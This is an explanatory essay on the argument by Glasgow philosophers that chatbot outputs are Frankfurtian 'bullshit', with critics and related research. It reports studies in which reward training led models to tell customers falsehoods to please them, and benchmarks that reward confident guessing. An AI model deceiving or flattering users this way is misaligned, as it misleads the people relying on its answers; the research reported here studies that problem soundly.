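# Joe Slater's popular writing on AI "bullshit": the Scientific American article and related interviews

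## The authors, their paper and Frankfurt's idea of bullshit

Joe Slater teaches moral and political philosophy at the University of Glasgow. In 2024 he and two Glasgow colleagues, James Humphries and Michael Townsen Hicks, became known well beyond academic philosophy for claiming that ChatGPT and similar programs produce bullshit, a word they use in a technical sense. They made the case to other academics in June in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024), and to general readers on 17 July in a Scientific American opinion article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*.

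ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods with complete assurance, and sometimes make up court cases or journal articles. People commonly call these statements "hallucinations". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the word in 2025 for cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", a definition that the philosopher Jeremy Wyatt quotes in his talk *Output first*. Slater and his co-authors think the metaphor is a bad one. They prefer "bullshit", which they apply to a chatbot's true outputs as well as the false ones that "hallucination" covers.

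Slater's other work is mostly about people's moral obligations. His University of Glasgow staff profile, *Joe Slater* (2024), mentions papers on the rationality of sports fans, the permissibility of abortion, juries in criminal trials and the extent of our duties to the global poor. He also writes on Kant. In *Kant and overdemandingness I*, Saunders, Slater and Sticker (2024) discuss the objection that we should reject, or at least moderate, an ethical theory that demands too much. Philosophers have traditionally raised this objection against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, and only recently against Kant.

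Humphries is a political theorist. University of Glasgow's *James Humphries* (2024) lists his interests as autonomy, political obligation, justice, and anarchist and Marxist theory. Hicks, a lecturer in philosophy of science and technology, has the background closest to the subject. Most of his papers are about laws of nature, chance and explanation, but University of Glasgow's *Michael Townsen Hicks* (2024) also lists a research interest in how people communicate about scientific theories and new technologies.

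Slater is listed last on the paper and first on the magazine article, but this means little, because the names are in alphabetical order on the paper and in reverse order on the article. Humphries is listed first on two later pieces by all three, a 2025 web article and a 2026 journal reply, both of which appear in the publication list on the University of Glasgow's page *Dr Michael Hicks*. The argument is the joint work of all three. Slater and Humphries have also published a two-page follow-up without Hicks, *Another reason to call bullshit on AI "hallucinations"* (2025).

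### The liar and the bullshitter

The technical sense of "bullshit" comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay *On Bullshit* first appeared in 1986 and became a short book in 2005. Frankfurt observed that everyone can recognize bullshit but there was no theory of it. He developed one by comparing the bullshitter with the liar.

A liar must think he knows what is true, because he means to lead his listener away from it, and a good lie has to fit the surrounding facts that the listener may already know. A bullshitter pays no attention to the truth and chooses or makes up his statements to suit some other purpose.

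Suppose a student's tutor asks him about a novel he has not read. He could lie and say that he finished it last night. Instead he says that the author treats the theme of loss with ambivalence. He neither believes nor disbelieves this, and says it because it is the kind of thing people say in seminars. It may even be true, since many novels are ambivalent about loss, but it would still be bullshit. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how someone made it.

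Frankfurt thought bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". A liar still responds to the facts, if only to contradict them, while someone who makes assertions without considering the facts may lose the habit of considering them. He also thought that people cannot avoid bullshit when they have to talk without knowing what they are talking about. He had politicians and opinionated citizens in mind, but the passage understandably appeals to anyone who has watched a chatbot answer every question fluently.

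### Soft and hard bullshit

Frankfurt's essay contains two different accounts of what makes the student a bullshitter. One comes from an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. His friend Fania Pascal, recovering from having her tonsils out, told him she felt like a dog that had been run over, and Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt supposes that Wittgenstein heard her remark as bullshit because she was not trying to get the description right. From this he draws his best-known formula, that the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are".

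Later in the essay, Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise" by passing himself off as someone who is trying to tell the truth. The bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts or about his own beliefs. On this stricter account, the seminar student qualifies only because he wants the tutor to think he is reporting on a book. Pascal hardly seems to qualify, since she was not trying to fool Wittgenstein about her knowledge of dogs.

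Wyatt takes Frankfurt to require both conditions, and the essay gives this reading some support. Frankfurt discusses the "bull session", in which friends try out opinions about sex or religion that nobody will hold them to. Such talk also lacks concern for the truth, yet he denies that it is bullshit because nobody pretends otherwise. Even the Pascal story is less clear than it looks, since the verdict on her remark is Wittgenstein's and Frankfurt calls the reaction "absurdly intolerant".

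Hicks and colleagues do not try to settle what Frankfurt meant. They treat bullshit as a genus with more than one species, which Frankfurt himself allowed in a later reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, and they define three terms:

- **Bullshit (general):** anything a speaker utters while indifferent to whether it is true.
- **Hard bullshit:** bullshit that comes with an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's "agenda", meaning what the speaker is up to.
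- **Soft bullshit:** bullshit that comes with no such intention.

They admit the soft kind partly because Frankfurt counts advertising among the classic cases of bullshit, and they doubt that the people who advertised Marlboro cigarettes with cowboys were pretending to believe their own message. Everyone expects advertisers to say misleading things. Their better reason is the harm that soft bullshit can do. Frankfurt feared what happens to a society that stops caring about the difference between true and false, and talk produced without regard for the truth can do that damage whether or not the speaker is hiding anything. This is a sensible reason to extend the concept, but a reader who keeps to Frankfurt's stricter account can accept their description of ChatGPT and still decline to call it bullshit.

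All bullshit is either hard or soft, depending on whether there is an intention to mislead. The authors therefore need only show that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth to establish that it produces at least soft bullshit. If ChatGPT has no intentions, they argue, it has no intention to convey truths and so is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, they must be the ones that suit its design, and because its makers designed it to produce text that passes for human writing, it is still indifferent to truth. The program can do better than chance, since true sentences may often be the likely ones, but this is compatible with indifference because a good human bullshitter also gets many things right.

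The argument that ChatGPT produces bullshit even if it has no intentions seems too easy to make, because a rock cannot care about the truth either, and no one would call a rock a bullshitter. The authors recognize this problem and answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences and seems to perform speech acts of its own. That helps, but it isn't quite enough. A speaking clock also produces meaningful sentences without caring whether they are true, yet its announcements are not bullshit, presumably because somebody built it to be accurate. The difference has to be that ChatGPT, as the authors also claim, is designed to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. The argument therefore depends on this claim about design even if ChatGPT has no intentions, and its inability to care about the truth gives the argument little support by itself.

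The authors also argue that the word applies because of how people use ChatGPT. A student who hands in an essay from ChatGPT doesn't much mind whether it is true, though he would mind if he asked for philosophy of science and got a recipe for Bakewell tarts. He wants a reader to believe that an attentive person wrote it. In this case the student is the bullshitter and ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine". People can also bullshit with a pen or a thesaurus, but the authors think ChatGPT is more than a tool of that sort because it composes the text, while a pen creates nothing unless someone directs it throughout.

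They are much more careful about whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which would require something like an intention to mislead people about what it is doing. They suggest two ways it could have one. The first is that ChatGPT was trained by a process rather like artificial selection, and some philosophers of mind hold that selection gives a thing purposes much as intentions do. ChatGPT's purpose would be to come across as a normal conversational partner. The second borrows from Daniel Dennett, who argued that it can be useful to treat a system as if it had beliefs and wants, simply because this helps to predict its behaviour. The authors argue that crediting ChatGPT with a bullshitter's aims predicts its behaviour better than crediting it with a wish to tell the truth.

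They admit that both routes rest on controversial views about minds. A simpler difficulty is that most people who use ChatGPT know they are typing to a program, and imitation that everybody knows about is not obviously deception. The authors would have to reply that a person can know this and still take each answer as an attempt to inform, which does seem to happen. At one point they are less cautious and write that, whether or not ChatGPT has intentions, there is an attempt to deceive "somewhere along the line", and that this justifies speaking of hard bullshit. Their definition allows this because it does not specify whose intention counts, but the deceiver is then a designer or a user rather than ChatGPT.

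### Publication and correction

The paper appeared online on 8 June 2024 in *Ethics and Information Technology*, as article 38 of volume 26. On 11 July, six days before the magazine article, the journal published a correction that made only copy-edits and left the definitions and argument unchanged. It fixes an ungrammatical sentence about connecting chatbots to databases and replaces several references to section numbers, which the paper's headings lack, with phrases such as "the next section". It also corrects the spelling of Cambridge and of a philosopher's name (Levinstein, not Levenstein).

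### An earlier article with nearly the same headline

The idea was not new in 2024. Wyatt calls the paper the spark for the recent debate, but he also lists seven earlier pieces, from 2022 and 2023, whose authors had argued or simply asserted that LLMs are bullshitters. One of these is *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting*, an opinion article published in the online science magazine Undark in April 2023. It was written by Carl Bergstrom, a University of Washington biologist who had co-written a book called *Calling Bullshit*, and Brandon Ogbunu, an evolutionary biologist at Yale. Fifteen months later *Scientific American* ran its article under the same headline with different punctuation, "ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating'—It's Bullshitting!", which the University of Glasgow still records. Magazine editors usually write the headlines, so the philosophers may not have chosen this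 one.

Bergstrom and Ogbunu trace "hallucination" to the 1980s, when researchers used it in work on language processing and image enhancement. They object that a hallucination is a false sense impression, and an LLM has no sense impressions. They find "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling a gap in memory with a false recollection, closer, but they reject it too because both words describe a malfunction. When ChatGPT gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion, it is doing what its makers built it to do, which is to make up a plausible reply. They then turn to Frankfurt and to Bergstrom's book, which defines bullshit as language meant to appear persuasive without regard to truth or logical consistency.

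They also foresee the objection that bullshitting requires intent, which a program may lack. They reply that somebody must have the intent, but it need not be the AI. Algorithms bullshit when their creators design them to impress or persuade people "without taking care to maximize the truth or logical consistency of their output".

*ChatGPT is bullshit* does not cite Bergstrom or Ogbunu, and the *Scientific American* article does not mention them. This is a little surprising, given how much the arguments have in common. Hicks, Humphries and Slater do cite a piece from the same month as Bergstrom and Ogbunu's article, by the technology journalist Benj Edwards, who favoured "confabulation", and they respond to him at some length. Their main addition to Bergstrom and Ogbunu's article is the distinction between soft and hard bullshit, which lets them use the word without identifying anyone who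 intends to mislead.

The difference affects whether the claim will stay true as chatbots change. On the Undark version, a chatbot bullshits because its makers did not take enough care over truth, and they can start to take more. The soft version would seem to hold even then, since no amount of engineering will obviously make a program care about truth. But if it also needs the premise that chatbots are designed to produce convincing text, not to be accurate, then evidence about how companies train their chatbots, and what they reward them for, bears on it too.

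## How the Scientific American article argues that chatbots bullshit

The three philosophers begin their Scientific American article with a lawyer who used ChatGPT to research a legal brief in 2023 and received citations to cases that did not exist. Their academic paper quotes Judge P. Kevin Castel, who described "bogus judicial decisions, with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations". The philosophers think this outcome was neither rare nor anomalous, and they explain it by describing how a chatbot writes. Legal citations are a good example for them because the form is so regular that anyone who has read enough citations could make up a convincing one without knowing any law.

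### Predicting the next token

ChatGPT's LLM learned from text that included billions of internet pages. Given a prompt, it works out which tokens (words or pieces of words) are most likely to come next, picks one of the top candidates, and repeats the process with the longer text. It does not always pick the most likely token, because some variety makes the writing more creative and more human. A setting called "temperature" controls this variety. Later, human trainers judge whether the outputs are sensible speech, and the company may add restrictions, such as ones to prevent racist remarks.

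To see what the temperature does, suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens could come next. The LLM gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(score/T), where exp is the exponential function and T is the temperature.

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
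| Sydney | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Raising the temperature increases the chance of a wrong city from about a third to about a half. This agrees with a remark in the academic paper that a higher temperature makes falsehoods more likely, but it holds here only because the true answer has the top score. If Sydney and Canberra swapped scores, raising the temperature would make the right answer more likely.

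The formula has no term for truth, which helps explain why Slater and his coauthors write that nothing about the process checks whether the text is true. But the scores come from training. If training had raised Canberra's score from 2 to 6, the program would choose it 99 times in 100 at T = 1. Training can give true answers higher scores, and how much it does so depends on the training text and on what the company rewards afterwards, so the formula alone cannot show that a chatbot is indifferent to truth.

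### Macbeth's dagger

Slater and his co-authors also see little reason to think that a chatbot's outputs connect to any internal representation, something inside the program that stands for a thing in the world. They use this point to criticise the word "hallucination". When Macbeth sees a dagger floating towards him, he is using his eyes in the normal way, but something has gone wrong. His sight is almost always reliable because it connects him to the world, so the dagger is a rare failure. They argue that ChatGPT has no such record of success. Its only function is to produce humanlike text, so a false answer is not a failed attempt to represent the world.

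On their view, ChatGPT bullshits even when it says true things. If the lawyer's citations had happened to be real, the program would have produced them in the same way, and they would still have called them bullshit. This follows Frankfurt, who judged bullshit by how someone made it. But the argument assumes that the same process produces both true and false answers, and that this process ignores the truth. If part of the process responds to truth, some true answers are not bullshit, and some false ones may be failures of a mechanism that usually works.

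The Scientific American article leaves out two parts of the academic paper that are relevant to its argument. It omits the distinction between soft and hard bullshit, and with it the authors' caution about the hard kind. More seriously, it omits the discussion of linking chatbots to databases, search engines and mathematical software, so it doesn't explain why a chatbot can't simply look things up, which many readers will wonder.

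In the paper, Slater and his co-authors reply that such links help only a little. ChatGPT connected to Wolfram Alpha, a program that does calculations, improved moderately on simple mathematics but still made mistakes, especially on problems with several stages. They attribute this to the LLM, which writes its query to the other program by guessing at likely text, as it does everything else, and so may send the wrong query or misinterpret the result. They also doubt that training in step-by-step reasoning would solve the problem completely, and add that the result might not be an LLM but "some broader form of AI". This qualification is important because many current chatbots reason in steps, search the web and run code.

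### From "cannot care" to "does not care"

The article's most direct argument is that chatbots are bullshit machines because they "cannot care" whether what they say is true. Frankfurt's bullshitter, by contrast, could care but doesn't. The Cardiff philosopher Sarah Fisher examines the step from "cannot care" to bullshit in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024). One could insist that indifference is a positive attitude of not caring, whereas Slater and his co-authors treat it as the mere lack of an attitude. Fisher doesn't pursue this objection, because she sees a problem earlier in the argument.

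On standard accounts, a person says something only if they have the right sort of intention. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to form the word "hi", but neither has said anything. If an LLM has no mental states, it is not a speaker, and it has said nothing to be indifferent about. The lack of a mind was supposed to make the label "bullshit" easy to apply, but it may rule the label out. Slater and his co-authors partly concede this when they write that treating ChatGPT as a partner in conversation might be "a bit of a pretense".

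Fisher's solution is to ignore attitudes and look at how a statement is produced. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as answering a factual question with a statement that the system has not assessed for truth or falsity. Plain next-token prediction fits this definition, so she broadly agrees with Slater and his co-authors about chatbots in their default state. But she argues that a chatbot stops bullshitting if it checks a statement before the user sees it or passes on one that it has retrieved from elsewhere. This holds even if the statement is false or the source is poor, since a person who sincerely repeats an error from a bad newspaper is not bullshitting.

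The authors count ChatGPT's use of Wolfram Alpha as more bullshitting, while Fisher thinks that ChatGPT is no longer bullshitting when the link works. Fisher seems right. If Wolfram Alpha computes the distance between two cities from their coordinates and ChatGPT reports the result, the answer depends on where the cities are, regardless of how ChatGPT came up with the query.

In a small test in October 2023, Fisher also asked ChatGPT to describe the time that John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described a misstep at a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers and a good-natured smile. When she used the same prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of the incident. It looked as if the program had begun to check its answers, but Fisher adds that other users could still get false accounts from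 similar prompts. The test therefore illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it.

Her standard for checking may be too generous, since the student who has not read the novel is still bullshitting if he glances at the back cover before the seminar. But under her definition, whether an answer is bullshit can depend on what the program did to produce it. That is an advantage over an argument from what chatbots cannot care about, which applies equally to every answer.

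### Representations inside the model

Later research has undermined the claim about internal representations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these features affect one another. When the model correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt never mentions Texas, so the original answer depended on an internal representation of Texas.

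The researchers also found a mechanism that works somewhat like a check. When Haiku acts as a chatbot, features that lead it to decline questions are active by default. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default ones. Haiku therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognize. The same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball" when it was continuing a text outside the chat format. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the chatbot named a seemingly random sport for him, sometimes chess.

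This mechanism can fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. Karpathy's name had partly activated the features for known answers, although the model had no reliable answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. The lawyer's invented cases may or may not have arisen this way. But the false citation of Karpathy is more like Macbeth's dagger than Slater and his co-authors allow, because it came from a failure in a mechanism that usually separates questions the model can answer reliably from those it can't.

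Recognizing a name is far from checking a fact, and nothing Lindsey and colleagues found resembles eyesight. They also warn that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they had to push the features very hard to change the model's answers. But a few clear cases are enough to counter the magazine article's broad claim, which covers "any kind of internal representation at all". The academic paper, "ChatGPT is bullshit", is more careful. It allows that one can loosely think of an LLM's internal vectors (lists of numbers) as representing the meanings of words, but insists that nobody knows how close this comes to what we call meaning.

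### Whether anything checks for truth

The article's claim that nothing checks for truth is closest to being right about the stage in which an LLM learns to predict text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this stage would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof uses the LLM as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid ones. Under conditions that usually hold after this stage, the LLM's rate of false output must be at least about twice its error rate as a classifier.

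LLMs have the most trouble with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the LLM should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, one model gave three different wrong dates, despite a prompt to answer only if it knew the date.

The mathematics also partly supports the authors on a deeper point. *Innovation* (2026), a later study of hallucination, notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no notion of truth apart from the documents. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. At this stage, then, an LLM learns what is true only as far as its texts are true. But much of what people know about history also depends on whether their texts are true, and people don't call historians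 bullshitters for that reason.

The claim fails for post-training, the further training that follows the initial training. The article describes it as human trainers judging whether outputs are sensible speech. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human ratings has reduced false outputs, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Companies now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results, code that has to pass tests, or proofs written for a checker such as Lean, which rejects any step that does not follow. The reward then depends on whether the answer is right, however convincing it sounds.

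Some checks happen while the chatbot is answering. It can search for a document before it replies, run a calculation, or check a proof in Lean and try again if the proof fails. An LLM answering from memory does none of this, so the article's description still fits it fairly well, but the description is out of date for chatbots in general.

Kalai and colleagues warn that search does not solve the problem, because the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally capable one that sometimes gives that answer. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a wrong answer. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then lose a point on average, so the model would score higher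 by saying "I don't know".

They compare the guessing model to a student who bluffs in an exam. This is a less serious charge than the magazine's. To get the most marks, a student who guesses has to pick the answer most likely to be right, so he is not indifferent to the truth, though he conceals how unsure he is.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, makes a stronger case for the authors that does not assume LLMs have beliefs. He argues that human raters prefer confident, complete answers to hesitant ones, so training rewards the appearance of knowledge and "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the reward pushes the model towards truth. This goes too far, given the evidence that human ratings have reduced some falsehoods. But DeVilling is right that good internal estimates are not enough. Suppose a model is 70% confident about each of fifty answers and gets 35 of them right.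 Its confidence is accurate, but if it states all fifty answers flatly, its users will not know to doubt any of them.

### Measuring indifference

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how training on human feedback affects a model's regard for truth. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Each model played a shop assistant serving a customer who could see the prices of three products and wanted one with a particular feature. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information either way. Across 3,600 scenarios, another LLM classified what the assistant told the customer.

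Before the training, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of the cases where it did not, and in 20.9% of the cases where the assistant had no information. After the training, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%.

These numbers show that the assistant misled customers more often, but a liar would do that too. To separate lying from bullshitting, the researchers devised a Bullshit Index:

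BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here y is 1 if the model claims that a statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The model's "belief", p, is the probability it gives to the statement's being true when the researchers put the matter to it as a multiple-choice question. The correlation between the two is

r = [(mean p when y = 1) − (mean p when y = 0)] / σ × √(q(1 − q)),

where σ is the standard deviation of p and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. An honest model's claims follow its beliefs, so r is close to 1. A systematic liar's claims reverse them, so r is close to −1. Both get an index near 0. If the claims have nothing to do with the beliefs, the index is near 1. This is Frankfurt's contrast between the liar and the bullshitter turned into a number.

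After the training, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it.

This is the best experimental support for the word "bullshit", though it comes from two small models rewarded for customers' immediate satisfaction. The researchers also report very high scores for two OpenAI models in a different test, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but these are harder to interpret. That test used only scenarios in which the truth was bad news for the customer. An honest model would believe and report the bad news nearly every time, so its beliefs and statements would vary too little to show much correlation, and it could also get a high score. The published correlations also don't match the scores. They would have to be ten times smaller to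 fit the formula.

The shop experiment supports the label "bullshit" but is awkward for the magazine article's argument. The index compares a model's claims with its beliefs, and the philosophers doubt that there is anything inside an LLM for its outputs to be connected to. They could reply that p, the index's measure of belief, is just another output, given in answer to a different question. But then the index would measure only whether two kinds of output agree, and they could no longer cite it as evidence that a model disregards what it takes to be true.

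The experiment also gives a different explanation of bullshit. The article argues that everything a chatbot produces is bullshit because it comes from token prediction, and that human trainers merely refine it. Liang and colleagues treat indifference to truth as a matter of degree, and they found that one kind of human feedback made it much worse. They think another kind can reduce it, in which what happens after a conversation is simulated before anyone rates the assistant's advice. The simulation might show the customer finding out what the product can actually do, for example. They report that this drastically reduced the problem.

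## Why the authors say the word matters, and what critics answer

In Scientific American, Slater and his co-authors argue that the word "hallucination" is harmful for at least three reasons. They say misleading terms make people more likely to misunderstand the technology, which they consider bad in itself. A term from human psychology also encourages people to see a chatbot as human. And people who regard the program as an agent may blame it for errors that its makers or users are responsible for.

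In the conclusion of their academic paper, they also warn that "hallucination" feeds hype, alarms the public unnecessarily, suggests fixes that might not work, and could misdirect specialists in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. For instance, if a chatbot is misperceiving its sources, the obvious fix is to connect it to real ones, but the authors think attempts to do this have failed.

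The magazine article loses little by leaving these points out. Looking things up reduces chatbots' errors but doesn't eliminate them. The word "hallucinate" also doesn't seem to have misled specialists much. Kalai and colleagues use it in the title of their paper, but their explanation is about statistics and grading. Slater and Humphries published their follow-up, whose title refers to one more reason, in the journal *AI & Society*.

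### Whether "bullshit" misleads people less

Many critics agree that "hallucination" is misleading. *What are AI hallucinations?* (Furze, 2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender shares Bergstrom and Ogbunu's objection that a language model doesn't perceive anything. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, the philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024) add that hallucinations occur in perception, whereas a chatbot's answer is writing, which cognitive scientists treat as a kind of action. But Pantsar and Fabry think "bullshitting" is the wrong word too.

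Pantsar and Fabry rely on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory of metaphor, in which a metaphor uses a familiar subject to explain a less familiar one. For example, "I'm a little rusty today" compares a mind to a machine. They describe three ways this can go wrong: the two subjects may be too different, it may be impossible to say which parts correspond, or the supposedly familiar subject may itself be obscure. "Life is hell" has the last problem, since most people understand life better than they understand hell.

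They apply this first to soft bullshit. They object that Slater and his co-authors describe ChatGPT as "engaged in the business of outputting utterances", and that the definition mentions an agenda, when a program is not engaged in anything and has no agenda. Neither objection is serious. The authors could easily reword the first phrase, and the definition only requires that there be no intention to mislead anyone about an agenda. A program without an agenda meets that requirement.

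Pantsar and Fabry argue more convincingly against the claim that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. They point out that being able to describe ChatGPT as if it intended to mislead people doesn't show that it has that intention. They also know of no evidence that OpenAI's developers set out to deceive users about what ChatGPT is for.

But their general test is too demanding. They reject all these metaphors partly because humans and chatbots are different kinds of system, but every metaphor compares things that differ. A computer virus isn't alive, but the name is useful because the program copies itself and spreads from one host to another. Likewise, whether "bullshit" works as a metaphor depends on whether chatbots disregard the truth.

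A bigger problem for the magazine article is that most people use "bullshit" to mean nonsense or lies, so a reader who hears that everything ChatGPT produces is bullshit will probably conclude that most of it is false. The authors don't believe this. They explain Frankfurt's sense of the word near the start of the article, but they end by telling readers to "call bullshit" on anyone who says "hallucination", where the word has its everyday meaning.

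Pantsar and Fabry consider whether the everyday meaning of "bullshitting" might be good enough for a metaphor. They answer that people probably don't share one meaning, since studies show that they differ even over "pain" and "lying". This counts against Slater and his co-authors because they want to improve public understanding, and a word that is accurate only with its definition attached is a risky way to do that. The soft definition doesn't help readers who never see the academic paper.

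### Seeing chatbots as human

The authors' second reason concerns anthropomorphism, particularly the ELIZA effect, which is the tendency to attribute human features to computer programs. ELIZA was a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It built its replies around keywords in what the user typed, and gave a remark with no content if it found none. The best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum reported that some people were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

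As an extreme case, the article mentions a Google employee who came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, went public with this belief about LaMDA in June 2022.

Both cases show how readily people see a mind in a program that talks, but not that the word "hallucination" makes this worse. ELIZA's users had never heard of AI hallucinations, and Lemoine, who formed his belief by talking to the program, spoke out months before the release of ChatGPT made the term familiar.

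The authors' other example, of people who trusted "self driving" cars too much, is better because there the label itself may mislead. But "self driving" describes an ability, and it isn't obvious that "hallucination", a word for a fault, would make anyone more trusting. The authors could reply that Macbeth's sight is normally reliable, so calling a chatbot's error a hallucination suggests that the chatbot's other answers are reliable too.

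Pantsar and Fabry note that OpenAI acknowledged some of this worry in a footnote to its GPT-4 technical report, which says that "hallucinations" may suggest anthropomorphism and give people a wrong idea of how the model learns. OpenAI still uses the word in the report. Pantsar and Fabry add that figures of speech may be riskier here than elsewhere, because most people understand that a thermostat doesn't literally want anything but may be less sure about a chatbot.

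The same worry applies to "bullshit", because a bullshitter is normally a person with purposes. The article describes ChatGPT as "trying to produce humanlike text" and says that "it's just bullshitting". The authors qualify this with "to the extent that ChatGPT intends to do anything", and they argue that calling it a "bullshit machine" helps to reduce the risk. The noun probably does help, because people don't assume that a machine wants to make what it produces. But the authors also use the verb, and a reader who repeats their claim is likely to say that ChatGPT bullshits, which makes it sound like a person again.

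No experiment seems to have compared how "hallucination" affects readers with the effect of "bullshit" or a plain word such as "error". The nearest evidence comes from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three short videos about LLMs or no video, and studied whether they thought LLMs could have intentions, remember things or feel tired. Presenting LLMs as companions affected the answers. Descriptions can therefore change how human a chatbot seems, but a video about companions is a much stronger influence than one word in a news story.

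Researchers could test the authors' claim by adapting an experiment by Parlangeli, at the University of Siena. Parlangeli gave 280 people a human-centred, technical or control introduction to an imaginary AI system and asked them how trustworthy the system was. Researchers could instead give people the same news story about a chatbot's invented citation, with the citation described as a hallucination, bullshit or an error, and then ask how far they trust the chatbot and who is at fault. For now, the claims that "hallucination" does harm and that "bullshit" would do less are both plausible guesses.

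### Who gets the blame

The authors' third reason is that people who attribute agency to chatbots may shift blame away from the programmers and users. They argue that this will matter more as the technology spreads into areas such as health care. In the academic paper, they credit a version of this point to Benj Edwards.

"Hallucination" sounds like an excuse. People blame Macbeth for what he does after seeing the dagger, not for seeing it. But the same distinction can be made with chatbots, and the court made it in the article's own example, when Judge Castel fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had invented. The word may be more useful as an excuse for the chatbots' makers. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that companies like "hallucination" because it hides a weakness of their product in a competitive market.

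The word "bullshit" may also direct blame at the wrong target. We blame bullshitters more than people who hallucinate, so saying "ChatGPT is bullshitting" might make the program seem more at fault. "Bullshit machine" is better here too, because it encourages people to ask who built the machine and who switched it on.

Even so, neither phrase determines how to divide the blame. If a chatbot invents a drug dose and a doctor prescribes it, how much the company, the hospital and the doctor are each at fault depends on what the company promised, whether the hospital tested the system and whether the doctor had time to check. People could investigate all of this and still call the error a hallucination.

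According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, a person who asserts something takes on a commitment, and the listener is entitled to hold them to it. Chatbots produce what look like assertions without anyone clearly taking on that commitment, and the paper argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy agent doesn't solve this problem. If that is right, the problem will remain whatever people call the errors.

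Chatbots' own words may also confuse people about responsibility more than anything journalists write. When a user points out a mistake, ChatGPT often apologizes. An apology normally expresses remorse and takes responsibility, but Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce apologies only because they echo what people say, and that there are reasons to doubt they can really apologize. The reply "I apologize for the error" invites users to hold the program responsible, even if they have never seen an article about hallucinations. The concern Slater and his coauthors raise about blame is at least as good a reason to ask companies to change such replies as it is to ask writers to replace the word "hallucination".

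### Routledge's case against a blanket judgement

Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, objects that "bullshit" is too sweeping a condemnation. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, an article for Times Higher Education, Routledge (2025) argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards the truth because of an ulterior motive. Routledge thinks the concept fails without that motive, since someone rehearsing a play or singing a song is indifferent to whether the words are true but is hardly bullshitting.

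The actor is a counterexample to the soft definition as the authors state it. He utters sentences with no concern for their truth and no intention to mislead anyone, which is all the definition requires. The authors could exclude him by adding that soft bullshit must be meant to pass for information. ChatGPT's answers might well meet that condition, since its makers offer it as a source of answers. But the label would then depend on what the makers are doing, as it does with the speaking clock.

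Routledge's practical objection is about universities. Hicks had told Times Higher Education, in *Blind faith tech bros driving cheating say ChatGPT critics*, that he hoped the paper's terminology might dissuade students from using the technology. Routledge, who attributes this hope to all the authors, thinks the word mainly helps people who want to ban AI from coursework or to set assessments that make it useless. He expects bans to fail. He cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% in 2024. When researchers at the University of Reading submitted coursework written by AI, 94% of it went undetected.

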